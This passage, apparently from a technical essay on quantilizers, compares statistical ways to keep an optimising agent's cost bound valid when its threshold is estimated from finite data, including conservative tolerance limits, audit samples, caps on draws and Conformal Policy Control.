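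A threshold that is too high weakens the cost bound here too. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β = 0.0002. The exact threshold is then 0.98, so the method chooses from the top 2%, and the largest density ratio is 100. If sampling error moved the threshold to 0.99, the method would choose from the top 1%, and the largest density ratio would double to 200.

The method's theorem requires a sample size proportional to 1/β, which in this example is 5,000 before constant and logarithmic factors. With 5,000 responses, the threshold error would typically change the density ratio by only about 6%. The method stops after N new draws and returns one more draw if it has accepted none, so the batch argument caps its cost factor at N + 1 even with a very bad threshold.

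Huang and colleagues prove that an approximately correct threshold preserves their guarantee on expected quality, up to a constant factor. In their tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate beyond some N, while the pessimistic method kept its accuracy. But a larger N improves both the threshold estimate and the chance of accepting a response, so these results don't show how much threshold error matters on its own. Yu and colleagues argue that the pessimistic method is too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual responses alike, including good ones.

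Researchers could run a cleaner test with existing data. The dataset that Khalaf and colleagues used has 12,600 responses for each prompt, with scores from the large reward model that stands in for true quality. Researchers could add scores from a flawed scorer, set a top-1% threshold from 1,000 of the responses, and use the other 11,600 to measure the threshold's tail mass and the quality of the responses that pass. About 116 of those 11,600 should clear an accurate threshold, enough to measure the tail mass to within roughly 9%. Repeating this with calibration samples of 100 or 10,000 would show how much sampling error lowers true quality. The test still couldn't measure harms as rare as the crash trade, which 12,600 responses would almost never contain.

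## Which procedures restore a guarantee with finite data?

With 1,000 calibration actions, a designer who wants the top 1% can restore the cost bound by setting the threshold at the 16th-largest utility instead of the 10th. The cost factor then stays at or below 100 for 95% of calibration sets, and the agent chooses from the top 1.6% of γ on average. Limiting the number of draws gives a looser bound, but it holds no matter how wrong the threshold is. Conformal Policy Control, a method from 2026, limits measured harm instead of the cost factor, so it works only for harms that people can observe and record.

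### Setting the threshold lower

The designer uses the earlier binomial sum to find the smallest k for which there is at most a 5% chance that k or more of the N calibration actions land in the top q of γ. The designer then sets the threshold to the k-th largest utility among those N actions.

For q = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the expected number is 10. The chance of 15 or more is 8.2% and of 16 or more is 4.8%, so k is 16. Large violations of the bound are rare, with the cost factor exceeding 125 in fewer than 1% of samples.

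The price is utility, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

| Calibration actions | k for the plain estimate | k for 95% confidence | Average tail mass | Average cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 4.0% | 33 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 1.6% | 67 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 118 | 1.18% | 85 |

Guaranteeing the bound only on average over calibration samples requires a much smaller change to the threshold. If the threshold is the k-th largest of N sampled utilities, the average cost factor is N/(k − 1), so k = qN + 1 makes it exactly 1/q. With 1,000 actions and q = 0.01, moving from the 10th-largest utility to the 11th lowers the average from 111 to 100, but the factor still exceeds 100 for 42% of calibration samples.

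The 95% probability applies to the single draw of the calibration sample, so the realised guarantee covers all later decisions together. In the earlier example of 20 decisions with a total cost factor of at most 100, the tail mass must be at least 79% for each decision. With 100 calibration actions, the designer should use the 87th-largest utility as the threshold instead of the 80th.

Statisticians call such a threshold a *tolerance limit*, a value computed from a sample that leaves at least a stated share of the population on one side, with stated confidence. Samuel Wilks developed the theory in 1941. Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, explain that a one-sided tolerance limit is equivalent to a confidence bound on a quantile. Engineers use Wilks's formula to decide how large a sample to draw or, as *Probabilistic risk bounds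 for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) describes, to choose the order statistic for a sample they already have, and a quantilizer's designer can do either.

Like detectors, most applications need the opposite limit. For example, *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) discusses a nuclear safety rule that uses the largest of 59 computed values as an upper limit.

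An upper limit of this kind requires a minimum sample size, but the quantilizer's limit does not. The tail mass of a single calibration action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 1% only 1% of the time. An agent that used this action as its threshold would choose from the top half of γ on average, which is safe but not very useful.

Because k must be a whole number, the confidence changes in jumps. With 100 calibration actions, a threshold at the third-largest utility fails 7.9% of the time and one at the fourth-largest fails 1.8% of the time, so the designer has to be more cautious than 95% confidence requires. Pourmohamad and colleagues propose a smoother method that uses the whole sample and is tuned by resampling. In simulations with 22 values from a heavy-tailed distribution, its upper limits averaged 4.9, against 9.4 for Wilks's method, and both covered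 the target about 90% of the time. But 22 is the smallest sample for which Wilks's method works at that setting, and at that size it has to use the largest value. A designer using the 16th-largest of 1,000 utilities would probably gain much less from the smoother method. Its proof also holds only as the sample grows without limit.

The binomial calculation also assumes that the sample represents γ. In *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias*, McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian (2026) simulated studies that over-represent long survival times, as can happen when researchers recruit people who already have dementia. They used the standard formula to choose sample sizes for limits that should cover 80% of the population with 95% confidence. In almost every setting, the limits achieved that coverage far less than 95% of the time.

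The same bias could be severe for a quantilizer. Suppose trading profits follow an exponential distribution, and a trade with twice the profit is twice as likely to appear in the record. The 16th-largest of 1,000 recorded profits then typically has a tail mass of about 0.23%, which makes the cost factor about 440. McVittie and colleagues can correct for bias, but only if they know something about how the sampled distribution relates to the target, as with importance weights.

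### Measuring the threshold on fresh actions

A designer can also leave the threshold where it is and measure its tail mass. This takes a separate *audit sample*:

1. Set the threshold by any method, then fix it.
2. Draw n fresh actions from γ and count how many reach the threshold.
3. Find the smallest tail mass that would produce a count at least this high with probability 5%. With 95% confidence, the true tail mass is at least this large.

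If 10 of 1,000 fresh actions pass, the lower limit is 0.54%, so the designer can promise a cost factor of at most 184. If 100 of 10,000 pass, the promised factor falls to 119. These factors match the earlier ones for thresholds set at the 10th-largest of 1,000 and the 100th-largest of 10,000, because both calculations use the same binomial sum.

To promise a factor of 100 from 1,000 fresh actions, the designer needs at least 16 to pass. A threshold with a tail mass of exactly 1% would meet this requirement only 4.8% of the time. For a 90% chance of meeting it, the tail mass has to be about 2.1%, so the agent gives up more utility than with the conservative threshold. A designer with 2,000 actions in total and no other reason to split them would do better to pool them and set the threshold at the 29th-largest utility, which gives an average tail mass of 1.45%.

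Splitting is worthwhile when the first sample can't be trusted to set the threshold, as with the scorer that memorised its calibration trades, where the cost factor was about 460 instead of 100. Only about two of 1,000 fresh trades would clear that threshold. With two passes, the designer could guarantee a factor no better than 2,800, which is far enough from 100 to show that something was wrong. The same check works for a threshold set from biased records or importance weights, provided the audit actions come from γ.

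An audit helps less when the threshold is extrapolated far beyond the data. Confirming that a one-in-a-million threshold has at least half its intended tail mass takes around ten million draws, which removes most of the reason for extrapolating.

The designer can try several thresholds on one audit sample without weakening the guarantee, as long as the scorer and the required count stay fixed. Every threshold with at least 16 passes lies at or below the 16th-largest audit utility, and that utility has a tail mass of at least 1% in 95% of samples. A designer who compares several scorers has to divide the 5% failure probability among them.

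An agent that draws from γ until an action passes the threshold also produces data for auditing that threshold as it runs. If 20 decisions have taken 4,000 draws instead of the expected 2,000, the tail mass is probably nearer 0.5% than 1%, but the agent has already acted 20 times by then.

### Stopping after a fixed number of draws

If the threshold is far too high, the agent must draw many actions before one passes, so limiting the number of draws also limits the damage. The agent draws at most m actions from γ and takes the first that passes, or the last one drawn if none passes.

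The agent takes a passing action a on draw j if the first j − 1 draws all fail, which has probability (1 − P)^(j−1), and draw j is a, which has probability γ(a). Adding these up and dividing by γ(a) gives:

density ratio of a passing action = 1 + (1 − P) + … + (1 − P)^(m−1) = [1 − (1 − P)^m]/P

Each of the m terms is at most 1, so the ratio is at most m for any P, which matches the bound for any rule that picks from m draws. The ratio is also below 1/P, so the cap never makes the agent less safe. The agent takes a failing action only if that action is the last draw and all the earlier draws also failed, so the density ratio of a failing action is (1 − P)^(m−1), which is at most 1.

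The chance that no action passes is (1 − P)^m. The table shows a threshold aimed at the top 1%, for two caps.

| True tail mass | Cost factor, m = 100 | Chance that nothing passes | Cost factor, m = 461 | Chance that nothing passes | Cost factor without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63 | 37% | 99 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 79 | 61% | 180 | 10% | 200 |
| 0.01% | 99.5 | 99% | 451 | 95% | 10,000 |

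With m = 461 and a correct threshold, the cap barely changes the agent's behaviour. Flamich and Wells show that stopping a sampler early changes the probability of any event by at most the chance that the sampler would have needed more draws, which is 1% here. With the threshold in the last row, the same cap reduces the cost factor from 10,000 to 451, and the agent mostly imitates γ.

The cap also makes the average cost factor finite when the threshold is the highest of 100 calibration utilities. In the earlier calculation of waiting time, this average was an infinite sum of 100/(100 + j). With m = 461, the sum has only 461 terms and equals about 173.

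If the designer needs a firm cap of 100, taking the last draw when all 100 are rejected loses a lot of utility. Even with a correct threshold, the agent takes an ordinary action 37% of the time, so the chosen action's average tail mass is 18.8%. Taking the best of the 100 rejected actions instead lowers the average to 1.04%, and the bound of m still holds because the agent still picks from m draws. However, if the threshold is far too high, this agent behaves like best-of-100, whereas one that takes the last draw behaves like an imitator.

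Another option is to do nothing when no action passes. This keeps the bound for passing actions, but it adds an action that may have zero probability under γ, and the theorem doesn't limit the harm that action can do. The harm is probably small when a trader skips a trade, but it might be large when a controller stops responding.

A designer can combine the cap with a conservative threshold. If the threshold is the 16th-largest of 1,000 utilities and m is 461, the cost factor is at most 100 with 95% confidence and at most 461 with certainty. The agent finds nothing acceptable in about 0.2% of decisions, averaged over calibration samples.

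### Conformal Policy Control

The procedures so far limit how much more likely any action becomes, without using information about which actions are harmful. People who can observe the harm can use those observations to decide how far the agent may depart from γ.

*Conformal risk control* is a method for setting a safety parameter so that the average loss on a new case stays at or below a limit α. It assumes that no loss exceeds a known maximum B and that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. The designer chooses the least cautious setting for which:

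(sum of the n calibration losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B counts the new case as having the greatest possible loss. With 999 calibration cases, losses of 0 or 1, and α = 1%, the designer can accept a setting with up to nine failures.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to an agent's choice of actions. They start with a safe policy, which plays the role of γ, and an untested optimised policy. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to the smaller of the optimised policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability. This reproduces the safe policy when β is small and the optimised policy when β is large.

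After clipping, the probabilities sum to ψ, and the agent has to rescale them to sum to 1. This can raise the largest density ratio, and so the cost factor, from the cap β to as much as β/ψ. Suppose an optimised trader makes the one-in-a-million crash trade half the time and otherwise copies γ. With β = 100, the clipped probability of the crash trade is 0.0001, and the other trades sum to about 0.5. After rescaling, the agent makes the crash trade about 200 times as often as γ does.

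The algorithm chooses β as follows:

1. Run the safe policy and record the loss from each action. Set some of the records aside for calibration, and use the rest to train the optimised policy.
2. Start with a very small β. Weight each calibration action by its probability under the clipped policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.
3. Estimate the largest weight a new action could have, and add an imaginary action with that weight and the maximum loss B.
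4. Compute the weighted average loss. If it is at most α, increase β and repeat from step 2. Otherwise, stop and use the last β that passed.
5. Draw actions from the clipped policy by rejection sampling.

Starting from the safe end matters because the expected loss may rise, fall and rise again as β grows. A designer who picked the largest β with a low estimated loss would tend to choose settings whose risk the sample happened to underestimate.

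An exact quantilizer can't serve as the optimised policy here. Every action it takes has the same density ratio, so clipping and rescaling would give back the same quantilizer. It also gives zero probability to actions below the threshold, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Mixing in a small share of the safe policy solves both problems. Prinster and colleagues suggest this for policies that rule out some actions.

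The theorem states that the expected loss on the next action is at most:

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here ε measures the stability of the chosen β as its average relative change when one calibration observation replaces another. If α is 0.2, B is 1 and ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.24. If α is 0.001 instead, the limit is about 0.051, or 51 times the intended risk. The chosen β therefore has to be extremely stable when harms are rare, but the theorem takes ε as given.

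### What the experiments tested

Prinster and colleagues first tested their extension of conformal risk control on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, without changing the model's policy. A filter removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share can rise as the filter gets stricter, because it also removes true claims. They tested 20 limits on the share, from 0.5% to 10%. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the false share stayed at or below each limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods. One of these, Learn Then Test, is more conservative because it is designed to give a high-probability guarantee.

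One experiment tested the full method by having a model choose which records to learn from next in three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The researchers labelled unusual records as likely to be infeasible and set a 20% limit on choosing infeasible ones. The method met the limit while the model's prediction error fell, and in some cases the error ended lower than without any control.

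Each run began with 48 records, of which about ten were for calibration. With ten equally weighted records, one failure gives an estimated risk of 2/11, or 18%, and two failures give 27%, which is over the 20% limit. The method can work with so little data because that limit is high.

In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose to more than 80% over 20 rounds of training. The method held the share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

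A further test on a two-dimensional optimisation problem had a limit of 40%. The method stayed well below it at all three settings of the search algorithm, while the uncontrolled version went well above it. Rewards were similar or slightly better with control.

These results are good evidence that the method can control frequent, minor failures, but weak evidence that it can control disasters that a calibration sample would probably not contain. Suppose the record contains no losses, α is one in 1,000, and the designer wants to allow a density ratio of 100. The n calibration weights sum to roughly n, so the estimated risk is 100/(n + 100), and n must be about 99,900 to keep that risk within α. The earlier rule-of-three calculation required 300,000 clean actions for the same limit. Conformal Policy Control needs only about a third as many because it doesn't provide 95% confidence.

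### Where the policy guarantee stops

Prinster and colleagues state that their guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration samples, so it may not hold for the particular policy in use.

The safe policy must already have an expected loss of at most α. Prinster and colleagues argue that this is a mild requirement, since the designer can choose a looser α when little is known. For rare harms, though, meeting the requirement amounts to knowing the base cost. The losses also need a known maximum, so the method can't cover a disaster of unknown size.

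The theorem assumes exact weights, but computing them requires summing probabilities over every possible ordering of the data. The algorithm instead treats all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from a sample of proposed actions. If that sample misses an action with a very large weight, the algorithm underestimates the risk. In the first round, when all the data come from the safe policy, the designer could avoid this error by using β/ψ, an upper bound on every weight, although ψ is itself an estimate.

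### Comparing the four procedures

The table assumes a target of the top 1%. For the audit, 1,000 actions set the threshold and another 1,000 test it.

| Procedure | Guarantee | Effect on utility | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative threshold (16th of 1,000) | Cost factor at most 100, with 95% confidence | Agent chooses from the top 1.6% on average | 1,000 scored actions once, then about 67 draws per decision |
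| Audit sample (at least 16 of 1,000 pass) | Cost factor at most 100, with 95% confidence | Agent chooses from about the top 2.1%, for a 90% chance of passing the audit | 2,000 scored actions once, then about 47 draws per decision |
| Cap of 461 draws | Cost factor at most 461, always | Nothing passes in 1% of decisions if the threshold is correct | At most 461 draws per decision, and about 99 on average |
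| Conformal Policy Control | Average measured loss at most α, plus the stability term | Depends on the optimised policy and on where the harm lies | A recorded loss for every calibration action, then 1/ψ draws from the optimised policy per decision |

For a quantilizer with a reliable sample from γ, the conservative threshold is the least demanding way to get a realised guarantee. Adding a cap on draws has almost no drawback and protects the operator if the sample is biased. An audit is worth its extra draws when the designer has a specific reason to doubt the threshold.

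Conformal Policy Control can allow much more optimisation when the harm is measurable and only weakly related to the score. Suppose 0.1% of base actions cause a recordable failure, and high-scoring actions fail no more often than others. The cost bound for a 0.01-quantilizer only guarantees a failure rate of at most 10%, although the true rate is still 0.1%. With enough data, Conformal Policy Control would detect this and permit larger density ratios. It can also take less computation. In the crash-trade example with β = 100, the agent needs about two draws per decision from the optimised policy, compared with 200 from the safe one.

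But a crash that nobody has recorded adds nothing to the measured loss. An operator worried about unrecorded harms can still limit the density ratio directly by stopping the search for β once β/ψ reaches 100, even if the measured loss would allow a higher ratio.
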